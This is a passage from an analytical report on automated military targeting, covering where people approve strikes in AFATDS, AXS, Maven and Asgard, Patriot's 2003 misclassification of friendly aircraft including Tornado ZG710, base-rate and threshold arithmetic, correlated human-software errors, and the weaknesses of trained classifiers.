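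Automatic forwarding in AFATDS is more flexible than Patriot's automatic mode, which Hawley described as mostly all-or-none. A commander can require approval for targets near a town and waive it for enemy rocket launchers in open country. But waiving approval means that people make the decision when they choose the settings, not when each mission arrives, so someone has to predict before the fighting which kinds of mission will be safe to send without further review.

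Automatic checks help because a computer compares every mission with every restriction, however tired the crew is. Hughes expected digital maps to reduce fratricide for this reason. But the checks depend on the data soldiers enter. In *Killing the Kill Chain*, Gracey, Higgins and Limpert describe what they see as trainers at the US Army's exercise centre in Hohenfels, Germany. Units often leave supporting units out of the database, so some fire missions never reach everyone who should receive them. Crews frequently fail to update their ammunition records after firing, so the computer may be planning with shells the guns no longer have. Uncertainty about who is observing and who is shooting can lead to fratricide.

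In a two-week US Air Force trial in Las Vegas in July 2025, which didn't involve artillery, teams matched weapons to targets with and without newer AI software. A general involved in the trial told reporters that the software produced ten options in roughly eight seconds, while the people produced three in about 16 minutes. Some of the software's options would not have worked, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The general gave the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor proposed for cloudy weather.

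The eight seconds don't include the time someone then needs to check the options. If an officer spends one minute on each of the ten, the task takes just over ten minutes, and the speed advantage falls from 120 times to about 1.6 times. The officer could regain most of the speed by checking only the first option, or by checking less carefully. Choosing a weapon that can't see through cloud is a fairly obvious mistake to an experienced officer, but subtler mistakes would take longer to find.

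Asgard combines several of these headquarters tasks in one program, PRIISM. According to Calibre Defence, it handles legal review, the estimate of harm to nearby people and property, and the choice of weapon. The call for fire then goes to the guns through the British artillery's existing fire-control application, or to a strike drone through Helsing's software. Calibre Defence doesn't explain how much of the legal review a lawyer still does. A lawyer who reviews a finished proposal on a screen has the same formal role as one in the room, but fewer chances to hear the doubts colleagues raised while preparing it.

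### How much time the software saves

Most of the publicly available figures come from the people who built, bought or command the systems. Boutelle and Filak reported performance tests in which AFATDS processed missions in 10 to 50 per cent of the time allowed by Army training standards. Those standards are targets for crews, and a good crew without AFATDS might also have beaten them.

A senior British officer told reporters in July 2025, after the exercise in Estonia, that Asgard's digital targeting chain took seconds or minutes, down from "hours or even days" (Rozouvan, 2025, *British Army's Asgard C2 and targeting network revealed*). General Sir Roly Walker, the head of the Army, said in the British Army announcement that hours had been reduced to minutes. A month earlier, he had claimed that the brigade in Estonia could act ten times faster and ten times further than the year before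 (Army Technology, 2025, *Next UK ASGARD iteration test due to take place in Q2 2026*). ARX Robotics, which makes a ground robot that fed targets into Asgard in Kenya, also says it made the process ten times faster (West, 2026, *ARX robot first to plug into British Army’s ASGARD network*).

These statements include no number of missions, average time or error rate. They cover finding a target and passing it to a weapon, but not loading the gun or the shell's flight. The exercise in Estonia was also easier than a war in at least one respect, because Asgard depends on radio links and Calibre Defence judged that the British had not fully dealt with Russian jamming. Connecting separate screens could plausibly save hours of conversation, but "ten times faster" is best treated as a commander's or manufacturer's estimate.

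Probasco found a reduction in staff that is easier to interpret. Using Maven, the 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq War targeting cell, widely considered the most efficient in US military history, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. However, the corps was firing at practice targets in exercises, while the 2003 cell faced a real enemy who hid and moved. The comparison also leaves out at least 21 companies that maintained the software.

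### Who approves the shot in late 2026

The US Army is replacing AFATDS with the Artillery Execution Suite (AXS), which it showed in 2024 at Project Convergence, its series of large technology experiments. At the time, it expected to complete the change by 2030, according to DVIDS's *Artillery Execution Suite streamlines flow of data for the modern battlefield* (2024). Until May 2025, AFATDS was the only software that could send a real fire mission to a gun or launcher. That month AXS sent one to a HIMARS, which went through the whole procedure without firing a rocket. The mission still had to pass through AFATDS, according to the U.S. Army's *Army’s developing Artillery Execution Suite completes first end-to-end fires thread*.

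The U.S. Army's *From Vietnam to the future* (2025) reports that the 4th Infantry Division marked its move to AXS in September 2025 with a ceremonial last mission on AFATDS, in which a Vietnam veteran fired an M777 howitzer. The 25th Infantry Division rehearsed with the same type of howitzer in February 2026, sending missions from the fire direction officer to the guns over a private 5G network. According to Bailey, that officer still works out "if, when, and how" to fire. The general in charge of the programme called AI a "decision aid" and said commanders would make the final judgement.

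Maven has spread much further. Forces News' *Nato wargame trains army of AI agents to counter Russian aggression* (2026) quotes the director of NATO's Maven task force as saying that all the US global combatant commands and NATO's military headquarters in Europe now have Maven. In December 2025 an American HIMARS unit practised with target data from Maven, according to the Department of War. ARI cites press reports that US forces used Maven, with Anthropic's Claude model built in, during the war with Iran in 2026, though its summary doesn't mention artillery specifically. The table shows where a person gives approval in each of the main systems, according to public sources.

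| System | What the software does | Where a person approves | How the mission reaches the weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Smart System | Highlights possible targets and routes requests | Analysts confirm the object; the chain of command approves the strike | Passes target data to the firing unit |
| AFATDS | Ranks targets, checks restrictions, pairs weapons | Wherever operators have set an intervention point | Sends the mission straight to the gun or launcher |
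| AXS | Calculates fire missions and sends them | The fire direction officer decides whether and how to fire | Sends the mission straight to the gun or launcher |
| Asgard | Recognises and ranks targets, suggests weapons | The commander chooses the targets | Uses the existing artillery fire-control application, or sends a message to a strike drone |

Maven and Asgard recommend targets, while AFATDS and AXS send missions. This distinction matters less once armies connect the systems, because a target found by Maven can then go to the software that sends missions. AFATDS has been able to forward some missions without approval since the 1990s. An army that wants a person to approve each mission must require this in its settings and orders, because the equipment no longer requires it. The gun crew still fires the shot but cannot judge the target.

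Ukrainian forces share maps and targets through their own software, including Kropyva, GIS Arta and Delta. Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS researcher who studies the war in Ukraine, said in 2026 that, for now, "nobody is talking about delegating decision-making to AI". Military Times' *US Army leaders say future European fight could mean 1,500 targets daily* (2026) quotes Bondar alongside American officers who are planning for a large war in Europe. They want to handle at least 1,500 targets a day, or one every 58 seconds. One of the officers, Colonel Jeffrey Pickler, called that "beyond the human scope".

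Army leaders have discussed an even faster pace for Maven. Probasco reports a goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, counting targets both chosen and dismissed. If the 20 people in the corps's targeting cell shared these equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision, or 36 seconds if two people had to agree on each one.

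## How the rate and pattern of errors change

At 1,000 decisions an hour, an error rate of 1 per cent would mean ten mistakes an hour. Software makes that pace possible and also changes which mistakes happen and how they are spread across a force. These changes depend largely on how readily the software raises an alarm.

### The decision threshold

A program that identifies tracks typically scores each one by how threatening it looks and raises an alarm when the score reaches a set level, called the decision threshold. Older systems that follow fixed rules may have no single score, but loosening a rule has much the same effect as lowering a threshold.

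The table shows what one program might do at three settings in the earlier invented example, with 1,000 friendly aircraft and 10 hostile ones. The numbers in the table are also invented.

| Threshold | Hostile aircraft missed | Friendly aircraft flagged | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 of 10 | 50 of 1,000 | 5% | 10 of 60 (17%) |
| Medium | 1 of 10 | 10 of 1,000 | 1% | 9 of 19 (47%) |
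| High | 4 of 10 | 1 of 1,000 | 0.1% | 6 of 7 (86%) |

The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless objects that the program wrongly flags. It is easy to confuse with the share of alarms that are false. At the medium threshold, the program correctly identifies 99 per cent of friendly aircraft, yet more than half of its alarms are false because friendly aircraft far outnumber hostile ones.

If *b* is the base rate, *d* the share of threats the program detects and *f* its false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*). With 1,000 hostile aircraft instead of 10, the program at its medium threshold would flag 900 of them and the same 10 friendly aircraft. Then 99 per cent of its alarms would be real, even though its detection and false-alarm rates would be the same as before.

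The best threshold depends on how much harm each type of error does. This comparison assumes that every alarm leads to a shot. If letting one attacker through is as bad as losing ten friendly aircraft, the medium threshold is best, because its errors are equivalent to losing 20 friendly aircraft, compared with 50 for the low threshold and 41 for the high one. If letting one attacker through is only as bad as losing one friendly aircraft, the high threshold is best. If it could be as bad as losing 50, the low threshold is best.

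Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Reducing both requires better evidence, such as data from another sensor or a more reliable IFF reply.

Commanders also get uneven feedback on their choice, because missed engagements are harder to trace than shootdowns. After the 1991 Gulf War, some alleged that overly strict IFF requirements had spared an Iraqi fighter that later shot down an American jet. According to *Avoiding Fratricide*, the Defense Department was uncertain but believed that a surface-to-air missile had destroyed the jet. The same chapter warns that friendly fire can leave soldiers too cautious, which in effect raises their own threshold for firing.

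### What the 2003 Patriot figures measure

During 30 days of the Iraq War in 2003, Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board (2005) judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. Friendly aircraft made about 41,000 flights in the same period. Patriot crews shot down two of these aircraft, which the system had misclassified as missiles.

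Two losses in 41,000 sorties is a rate of about 0.005 per cent. But Patriot's American crews engaged only 11 objects in the war, and two of them, or 18 per cent, were friendly aircraft. Hawley reports that the 18 per cent figure prompted the general in charge at Fort Bliss, the Army's air-defence centre, to ask for a study of how the crews had performed.

Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. A pilot about to fly past the batteries would want to know the risk per sortie, while a crew deciding whether to believe an alarm would want to know how often the objects that Patriot engages turn out to be friendly. Even 18 per cent may not be the right figure for the crew, since it leaves out any false alarms that crews recognised in time.

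The share of engagements against friendly aircraft, 18 per cent, reflects how few missiles Iraq fired as well as how well Patriot told aircraft from missiles. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles at the defended areas instead of nine, and Patriot had engaged them all and made the same two mistakes, the share would have been 2 in 902, or about 0.2 per cent. The software would have been no better, and a pilot's risk would still have been one in 20,500 per sortie. In practice, crews under such a heavy attack might well have made more mistakes.

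The Defense Science Board put the ratio of friendly aircraft to enemy missiles at 4,000 to 1. It concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation, with crews trained to trust the software, would be needed against heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to this war. The argument is persuasive because nine missiles in 30 days were unlikely to overwhelm the crews by number, although each one still left them very little time.

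A rate of 0.005 per cent matters because the danger from the enemy was also small. The US Air Force's *Operation IRAQI FREEDOM* (2003), an initial count from the closing days of the campaign, lists seven manned coalition aircraft lost to enemy fire. Six were helicopters and one was an A-10 attack jet, so on that count Patriot shot down twice as many coalition jets as the Iraqis did.

The friendly-fire figures from 1991 need similar care. *Avoiding Fratricide* argues that friendly fire's 24 per cent share of American combat deaths was high partly because so few Americans died from any cause. Investigators had also become better at recognising friendly fire. Only American tanks used depleted-uranium shells in that war, which left a detectable trace on whatever they hit.

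### Why sorties are only a rough count

In the rate per sortie, each flight counts as one chance for a battery to make a mistake. The US Air Force counted 41,404 sorties between 19 March and 18 April 2003, excluding special operations flights and Army helicopters. Tanker and airlift flights made up about two in five of these, and some probably never came near a Patriot radar. But a fighter returning from Iraq might have passed several batteries, each of which had to classify it. A battery that lost the track and found it again might have had to classify the same aircraft twice.

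The Defense Science Board reasoned that with 60 Patriot fire units in the region, there could have been millions of observations of friendly aircraft, enough that even a very unlikely failure could cause a shootdown. If every unit had observed every flight once, there would have been about 2.5 million observations and one shootdown for every 1.2 million. The actual number of observations is unknown, so this calculation shows only how much the error rate depends on what is counted.

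Two events are also too few to establish a rate. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly one shootdown in 6,000 sorties to one in 170,000. Even that range holds only if the two losses were independent, which is doubtful because the batteries ran similar software.

An error this rare is hard to find in a test. At one shootdown per 20,500 flights, a trial with 500 friendly flights would have about a 2 per cent chance of producing one. Testers can learn more from the mistakes that come before a shootdown, such as misclassified tracks, which are more common and appeared in Patriot's operational tests.

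### Why a human check catches fewer errors than expected

A person who checks the software's targets should catch most false alarms if the two make errors independently. Suppose, for illustration, that the software wrongly marks 5 per cent of friendly aircraft as hostile, and that a person judging the same aircraft would also be wrong 5 per cent of the time. Both would then be wrong about 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 per cent of friendly aircraft. Out of 1,000 friendly aircraft, the software would flag 50 and the person would approve a shot at two or three of them.

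The operator's judgement is rarely independent of the software's. An operator who sees only the symbol the computer has assigned to a track has little else to go on. If the software labels 5 per cent of friendly aircraft as hostile and the operator approves 80 per cent of those mistakes, 4 per cent of friendly aircraft, or 40 in 1,000, are wrongly approved as targets. The operator then stops one false alarm in five, whereas an independent check would have stopped 19 in 20.

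Testing the person and the software separately would not show whether they tend to make mistakes on the same aircraft. If the software misidentifies 5 per cent of aircraft, an operator who misidentifies 80 per cent of those and 1 per cent of the rest will misidentify about 5 per cent overall. That operator would look exactly as reliable as one who made mistakes at the same rate but independently of the software. To find the difference, testers have to give the operator cases in which the software is wrong.

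There is reason to think that Patriot crews' checks were far from independent of the computer in 2003, although the 80 per cent figure was not measured on those crews. Hawley quotes the general who requested the study complaining of the operators' "absolute trust in automation". The crews also lacked good information of their own. IFF performed very poorly in that war, so a missing reply could count against a friendly aircraft in both the computer's classification and the operator's judgement.

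Human approval can block correct shots, even when the person judges independently of the software. If the software and the person each miss 5 per cent of hostile aircraft, and both must agree before the battery fires, the battery will fail to engage 9.75 per cent of them. Adding an approval step therefore increases the share of hostile aircraft missed, as raising the threshold does.

The same caution applies to any pair of safeguards. *Avoiding Fratricide* gives a hypothetical example in which one group claims that better knowledge of the battlefield would prevent 75 per cent of friendly fire, and another claims the same for better IFF. Both could be right, but the percentages cannot be added because the safeguards would prevent some of the same incidents. If the two worked independently, about 6 per cent of incidents would remain. If they prevented exactly the same incidents, 25 per cent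 would remain, and the second safeguard would add no protection.

### One fault in every battery

Crews differ in habits, experience and fatigue, so their mistakes tend to be scattered. Batteries running the same software share its faults and can all make the same mistake at once. A bad day can therefore bring many more mistakes than it would with human crews, even if the average number stays the same.

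The crews of a force with 60 batteries might together make one identification mistake a day. Another force of the same size might have a software fault that appears only in unusual conditions, on average one day in 60, and causes one mistake at every battery when it does. Both forces average one mistake a day, but the second typically goes 59 days without any and then makes 60 at once.

When 60 battery crews select their own targets and one makes a mistake, headquarters can warn the other 59. If all 60 batteries use the same program and make the same mistake within minutes, headquarters may have no time to warn them. Agreement between batteries also becomes weaker evidence that an aircraft is hostile, because a second copy of the program working from similar radar data adds little to the first, whereas a second crew judging independently adds some support.

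The clock fault behind the 1991 Dhahran failure was a shared fault of this kind, since any battery with that software would have developed it if left running long enough. It is less clear whether a shared fault caused the 2003 shootdowns. Patriot mistook one aircraft for an anti-radiation missile and the other for a ballistic missile. Hawley links both errors to the classification problem already seen in tests, which suggests a shared weakness, though not necessarily a single fault. The Defense Science Board cautioned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes.

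Engineers can often reproduce a shared fault and send the same correction to every battery, which they can't do for the mistakes of 60 tired crews. However, the batteries remain exposed until the correction arrives, as they did at Dhahran.

Human mistakes can also cluster. Crews who have the same training or heard the same warning may misread a situation in the same way, and one confused person can repeat a mistake several times in a row. In 1994, two American F-15 pilots misidentified two US Army Black Hawk helicopters by eye over Iraq and shot them down, killing 26 people.

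### Human error in 2026

People still shoot down friendly aircraft in cases where there is no sign that an automated battery was involved. On 2 March 2026, the third day of the war between the United States and Iran, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM blamed Kuwaiti air defences and said the shootdown happened during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones.

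Most later reporting points to a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter rather than a missile battery. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report in which an unnamed US official said one pilot launched three missiles at the American jets. A second official said the launches came soon after several Iranian drones entered Kuwaiti airspace. Janes called the single-pilot account uncorroborated.

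Video of the incident also suggests an attack by another aircraft. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026) describes footage that is probably genuine but has not been authenticated. In it, an F/A-18 and a burning F-15E appear close together, at a range where the F/A-18's pilot could have seen the target. A former F/A-18 pilot told TWZ that a ground controller might have given the Kuwaiti pilot bad directions, but thought even this barely plausible for three aircraft.

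The usual precautions should have made such a mistake unlikely. A former US Air Force fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a pilot on an air-defence mission first sends an IFF query and, if there is no friendly reply, identifies the aircraft by eye. It was unclear whether the F-15Es had their IFF switched on. Kuwaiti forces were also tense because an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at a Kuwaiti port the day before.

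Seven months later, the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, still listed the three jets as destroyed by friendly fire without explaining why.

Even less is known about the F-16 that CENTCOM says was lost on 4 December 2026 to "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft. The loss followed Iranian drone and missile attacks on ships and American forces. Associated Press' *US military says F-16 went down in the Mideast after 'incorrect targeting'* (2026) noted that the military had not said whether the jet was struck. Later that day, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) quoted an unnamed US official confirming that the jet crashed after American forces fired on it. The pilot ejected and was in good condition, and the investigation was continuing.

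The Pentagon now calls friendly fire "incorrect targeting". Its chief spokesman announced the change on the day CENTCOM explained the F-16's loss, according to Toropin. The term does not indicate whether a pilot, a controller, a sensor or a program made the mistake.

Neither incident is evidence against automated targeting. They also don't show how people judge targets without any automation, because a fighter's computer handles some of the steps in an engagement. The former pilot told TWZ that the F/A-18's radar forms a track almost immediately and the display signals when the missile can reach the target. That signal covers only range and aim, so the pilot still has to know whose aircraft it is.

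The two incidents also cannot be used to calculate a human error rate to compare with Patriot's one shootdown per 20,500 sorties, because CENTCOM's statements do not include how often armed pilots met friendly aircraft they had to identify. A fair comparison would also require similar conditions, and a pilot close enough to see another jet has evidence that a Patriot crew looking at a symbol does not.

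## How air-defence software mistakes friendly aircraft for threats

An air-defence computer uses a series of radar positions and a few other clues to classify what it is tracking as an airliner, a fighter or a missile. In March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet coming in to land in Kuwait after the jet's movement met the system's criteria for a missile.

### Sorting tracks by how they move

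The computer calculates an object's speed, heading and rate of descent from two positions and the time between them. With more positions, it can also detect whether the object is turning and estimate where it will come down. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) describes how Patriot's computers use altitude, speed and trajectory to distinguish aircraft from missiles, and one kind of missile from another.

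An anti-radiation missile homes in on a radar's transmissions, so the battery it is targeting will detect a fast object approaching and eventually diving. A jet returning to a nearby airfield can look much the same.

| Cue | Anti-radiation missile | Returning jet |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Fast, but types differ widely | Fast until it slows to land |
| Heading | Towards the battery's radar | Towards the runway, which may lie in nearly the same direction |
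| Descent | Dives at its target | Descends to land |
| IFF | Never replies | Doesn't reply if its transponder has failed |

At long range, heading is a weak clue to whether an aircraft is attacking. Suppose a battery stands three miles to one side of a runway. When a jet flying straight at the runway is 20 miles out, its heading is less than 9 degrees away from the direction of the battery. At five miles the difference is 31 degrees and the jet is clearly not heading for the battery, but a real missile might already have hit the radar by then.

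The computer also needs limits for each cue, and more aircraft fall within wide limits. For example, one hypothetical missile flies at 700 to 1,000 metres per second at heights of 10 to 15 kilometres, and another flies at 250 to 350 metres per second below 3 kilometres. A simple rule that covers both might accept any speed from 250 to 1,000 metres per second and any height up to 15 kilometres. A jet flying at 260 metres per second and a height of 5.5 kilometres would then fit the rule, although neither missile flies at that height. Patriot's actual limits are not public, but investigators of the Tornado's loss found them far too wide.

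### The loss of Tornado ZG710

The fullest public account is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a six-page summary of the RAF board of inquiry. McCarthy reanalysed the case in a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (2013). McCarthy examined how each level of command controlled the level below it, because an accident can happen even when no single part has failed.

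The battery was protecting troops at Camp Doha in Kuwait from Iraqi missiles. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The crew therefore lacked the wider picture of the airspace that headquarters would normally have sent. According to McCarthy, running the battery this way was a deliberate choice, because the troops needed protection before the equipment arrived.

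The battery also had no codes loaded for Mode 1, the simpler, unencrypted form of IFF that coalition aircraft used alongside the encrypted Mode 4. The data link normally delivers such codes, and without it the crew would have had to get them some other way and type them in. The battery's Mode 4 equipment worked, but it was the crew's only electronic means of recognising friendly aircraft.

Groundcrew had checked the Tornado's Mode 4 IFF before the engines started and found it working. An RAF missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft logged no fault. On the way home, the crew confirmed that their IFF switches were in the right positions. Yet the board found no firm evidence that the jet had responded to any IFF query during the mission.

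At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, still 22 March in Britain, the Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base behind another aircraft and had just begun its descent, at 17,938 feet. The battery's crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them. The system queried the track and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and their rules of engagement allowed them to fire at such a missile in self-defence. They launched one interceptor, which killed the pilot, Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main, and the navigator, Flight Lieutenant David Williams.

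The IFF query added little as a second check on the computer's label because, according to the Ministry of Defence, Patriot's criteria for hostile missiles already included the lack of an IFF reply. A crew who saw the missile symbol and then noticed the missing reply were counting the same fact twice. The board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the shot.

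The label also determined what the crew were allowed to do. According to the Defense Science Board, Patriot's assigned role in this war was to engage ballistic missiles and, in self-defence, anti-radiation missiles, but not aircraft. If the computer had classified the Tornado as an aircraft, even a hostile one, shooting it down would have been outside that role. Because the software classified it as a missile, a rule permitted the crew to fire.

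The board thought the criteria were so broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles found around the world. It wanted much tighter criteria, based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. This would probably have helped, though a narrower rule is more likely to miss a missile that intelligence officers didn't know about. McCarthy points out that the crew could have entered narrower criteria by hand if the battalion had sent the instruction over the voice relay. The relay was too slow for checking a track during an attack, but it was good enough for passing on new settings beforehand.

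The board believed that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew had little reason to expect this, because their training had covered generic threats and did not focus on Iraq's weapons or on recognising false alarms. Waiting would also have been dangerous if the missile had been real.

The Tornado's crew had followed the published speeds and heights for their return, but those procedures had been written without considering the positions of the Patriot batteries. A separate procedure existed for aircraft whose IFF had failed, but the crew would have needed to know about the failure to use it. The board named eight contributory factors, on both the American and British sides, and did not rank them.

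### Where the accounts differ

Hawley puts the time available at less than 10 seconds, while the board puts it at one minute. They may have counted from different moments, such as when the symbol first appeared and the last point at which the crew could fire, but neither Hawley nor the board explains the starting point. The board's figure has better support because its members had the jet's data recorder and witness statements from both countries, while Hawley mentions the shorter time in passing, in a sentence about ballistic missiles.

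American and British officials also emphasised different causes. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that CENTCOM officials attributed the misidentification to a failure in the Tornado's transponder. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that there was no single cause, and listed the IFF failure alongside the wide criteria and rules of engagement that didn't protect a friendly aircraft with a failed transponder. The facts in the two accounts are compatible, because a working transponder would have saved the Tornado and tighter criteria might also have done so.

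The RAF board called the battery's crew fully trained. CENTCOM's investigators found no negligence, and the US military disciplined nobody. But at the 2006 inquest the coroner, Andrew Walker, called the deaths "entirely avoidable", according to BBC News' *RAF Iraq deaths were 'avoidable'* (2006). Walker found the crew inadequately trained and criticised the decision to put the battery so close to a busy flight path. The US Army's board of inquiry, as Hawley quotes it, said Patriot was too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard". The coroner and the RAF board may disagree less than it seems, because a crew can complete all the required training and still be unprepared if the training is poor.

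A smaller discrepancy concerns the descent. McCarthy writes that the Tornado was diving rapidly towards the runway in a combat landing, which would make the computer's mistake easier to understand. The RAF board's summary mentions only that the descent had just begun. McCarthy relied on that summary and cites no flight data, so McCarthy may have assumed the steep dive from how such landings usually go.

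Nobody established exactly what was wrong with the Tornado's IFF. The board ruled out external damage and found that the navigator had not switched it off. It considered a power failure most likely, because some power failures gave no warning in the cockpit. It is also unclear why nobody noticed earlier in the mission that the IFF was not responding. McCarthy notes that controllers commonly query aircraft entering their airspace, and that neither the British summary nor the Defense Science Board's mentions such a check on this flight.

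### Tracks with nothing behind them

Theodore Postol, an MIT professor and long-standing critic of Patriot, suggested another cause. As MIT Technology Review describes his theory, batteries close together may have picked up each other's radar signals. The computers could have turned these into false targets and then matched them with real aircraft nearby. Postol also thought the interceptors were faulty, because two of them turned sharply to reach jets that were not where the supposed missiles should have been.

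Postol's theory is unproven, and the RAF board had a simpler explanation for the Tornado, which was that the jet's own flight profile met the criteria. The theory fits the second shootdown better. On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Hawley writes that the system had reported a false ballistic missile track, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. He doesn't identify the source of the interference, so his account supports only part of the theory.

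If Hawley is right, the two losses call for different remedies. In the Tornado's case, the computer misclassified a real object, and tighter criteria could help prevent that. They would do less about a false track that looks like a ballistic missile, because the track would meet even well-chosen criteria. An IFF reply might not help much either if the computer doesn't connect it to that track. A second radar in a different place would be more useful, since it would probably detect the jet but no missile.

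### The F-16 that fired back

On 24 March, the day after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf in Iraq. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile at the radar, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. The missile, the same type of weapon that another battery had mistaken the Tornado for, hit the radar. Dawn's *F-16 attacks Patriot radar* (2003) quotes an unnamed US defence official as saying that there were no casualties because the radar stood some distance from the rest of the battery.

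CENTCOM said the missile damaged the radar, but Trench Art later reported that the missile destroyed it. The pilot faced the same identification problem as a Patriot crew, but from the air. A radar lock can be the last step before a launch, and the warning doesn't necessarily show whose radar it is. According to the Defense Science Board, the pilot attacked a battery "believed to be an enemy surface-to-air missile system".

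Trench Art quotes Benjamin Lambeth's history of the air war, which reports that many allied pilots considered Patriot a greater danger than any Iraqi missile. When a Patriot radar locked on to them, some released chaff to confuse it and manoeuvred hard while calling for someone to make the battery stop. One F-16 pilot seemed pleased that there was now "one radar they can't target us with any more". The remark shows how frightened pilots were but is poor evidence that this pilot meant to hit a Patriot, and the Air Force insisted that the attack was an accident.

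It is not publicly known why the radar locked on to the F-16, so the incident isn't proof of another classification error. The incident does show that a battery can draw fire from its own side without launching a missile. A pilot who fears the battery may also dive or turn sharply to escape its radar, which could make classification harder because the computer uses speed, heading and descent to classify the jet. There is no public report that this happened in 2003.

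### What the investigators had already been told

The Defense Science Board counted the two shootdowns and the F-16's attack as three fratricide incidents and identified three shortfalls behind them. One was that Mode 4 IFF "performed very poorly". It had also performed poorly in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had been determined enough to fix it. The board recommended repairing Mode 4 and also providing safe return corridors, so that an aircraft's safety would not depend on its transponder alone.

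Poor shared awareness was another problem. The communication links between Patriot batteries, AWACS radar aircraft and the Navy's Aegis ships were inadequate, although people assumed that the three routinely shared what they detected. The ability to work out which tracks from different sensors belonged to the same aircraft was also inadequate. A battery could be "very much alone", with a weak connection even to its own headquarters. For example, other people knew about the Tornado's return flight, but the Patriot crew did not.

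The board also criticised the largely automatic protocol, which was poorly suited to this war, and Patriot's displays and software. It warned that later wars would probably be harder, because Patriot would have to deal with enemy aircraft and missiles at the same time. Operators could no longer assume that almost every aircraft was friendly.

According to Hawley, users never learned in training that Patriot had misclassified tracks in earlier tests, so they went on believing it would not confuse an aircraft with an anti-radiation or ballistic missile. The crew that fired on the Tornado therefore saw a missile symbol without knowing that aircraft sometimes produced one. A warning might not have changed their decision, since they had only a minute to make it, but it would have given them a reason to consider another explanation.

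Developers kept looking for technical solutions. According to Hawley, these included more artificial intelligence and non-cooperative target recognition, which identifies an aircraft without needing a reply from it.

### Classifiers that learn from examples

A newer approach is to train a program on recorded or simulated tracks that people have labelled. The program adjusts its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. It can learn that a speed is suspicious at one height but normal at another, which avoids the problem with wide, separate limits for each cue.

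A trained program can also use details of the radar echo that would be hard to put into a written rule. These details matter most for small drones, which can fly at similar speeds and heights to birds. Spinning propellers and flapping wings shift the frequency of the returning radar waves in different patterns, and a program can learn to tell them apart. The patterns are harder to detect when the drone is far away or the radar beam is on it only briefly. A program trained on clear, close recordings may do much worse at the ranges where a crew most needs a warning.

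Something similar could happen with friendly aircraft. If nearly every friendly jet in the training data answers IFF queries, the program may learn to rely on the reply and give little weight to how friendly jets move. It would then be poor at recognising a friendly jet that was coming in to land without replying, as the Tornado was, even though nobody had written a rule that caused the error.

An average test score can hide this. Suppose a test of 10,000 tracks includes 20 silent friendly jets on approach. A program could get all 20 wrong and everything else right, and still score 99.8 per cent. To reveal the failure, testers would have to think of this case in advance and report its results separately. The score can also be too high if parts of the same flight appear in both the training data and the test, because the program has then trained on data very similar to what it is tested on.

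Operators can't rely on the program's confidence to reveal a mistake. Many classifiers give each possible label a raw score *z* and turn the scores into percentages by dividing e^*z* for each label by the sum of e^*z* over all the labels. If the scores are 1 for an aircraft, 3 for an anti-radiation missile and 0 for a ballistic missile, the program is about 84 per cent confident that the object is an anti-radiation missile. If the object doesn't closely resemble anything in the training data and all three scores are 6 points lower, the confidence is still 84 per cent, because the percentages only compare the labels with one another. Adding an "unknown" label or setting a minimum raw score helps with objects that look strange, but not with a friendly aircraft that looks like a familiar threat.

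Mistakes like these are also harder to trace. The RAF board could examine Patriot's criteria, see that they covered missiles from all over the world, and recommend narrower ones. A trained program may have millions of internal numbers and no single limit that someone set too wide. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that brittleness and opacity are design problems that operators can do little about once a system is in service. It recommends that, before the military awards a contract, developers show where a system can be trusted and where it is most likely to fail. That would help less with conditions nobody has thought to test.

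When developers retrain the program after a new failure, as Maven's did, they also have to repeat the old tests, because retraining can make the program misclassify tracks it used to classify correctly.

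## How automated artillery targeting hits the wrong place or people

Unlike a Patriot interceptor, which steers towards its target, an ordinary artillery shell flies to a point that the crew chose before firing, so even an accurately aimed gun will hit the wrong place if the coordinates are wrong or the target has left. The older chain of observer, fire direction centre and gun crew gave people several chances to notice such mistakes. Software removes only some of those chances, and which ones it removes depends on the kind of mistake.

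### The right target with the wrong coordinates

An observer can recognise an enemy position correctly and still report the wrong location. The best-documented case was an air strike, but someone calling for artillery could make the same mistake.

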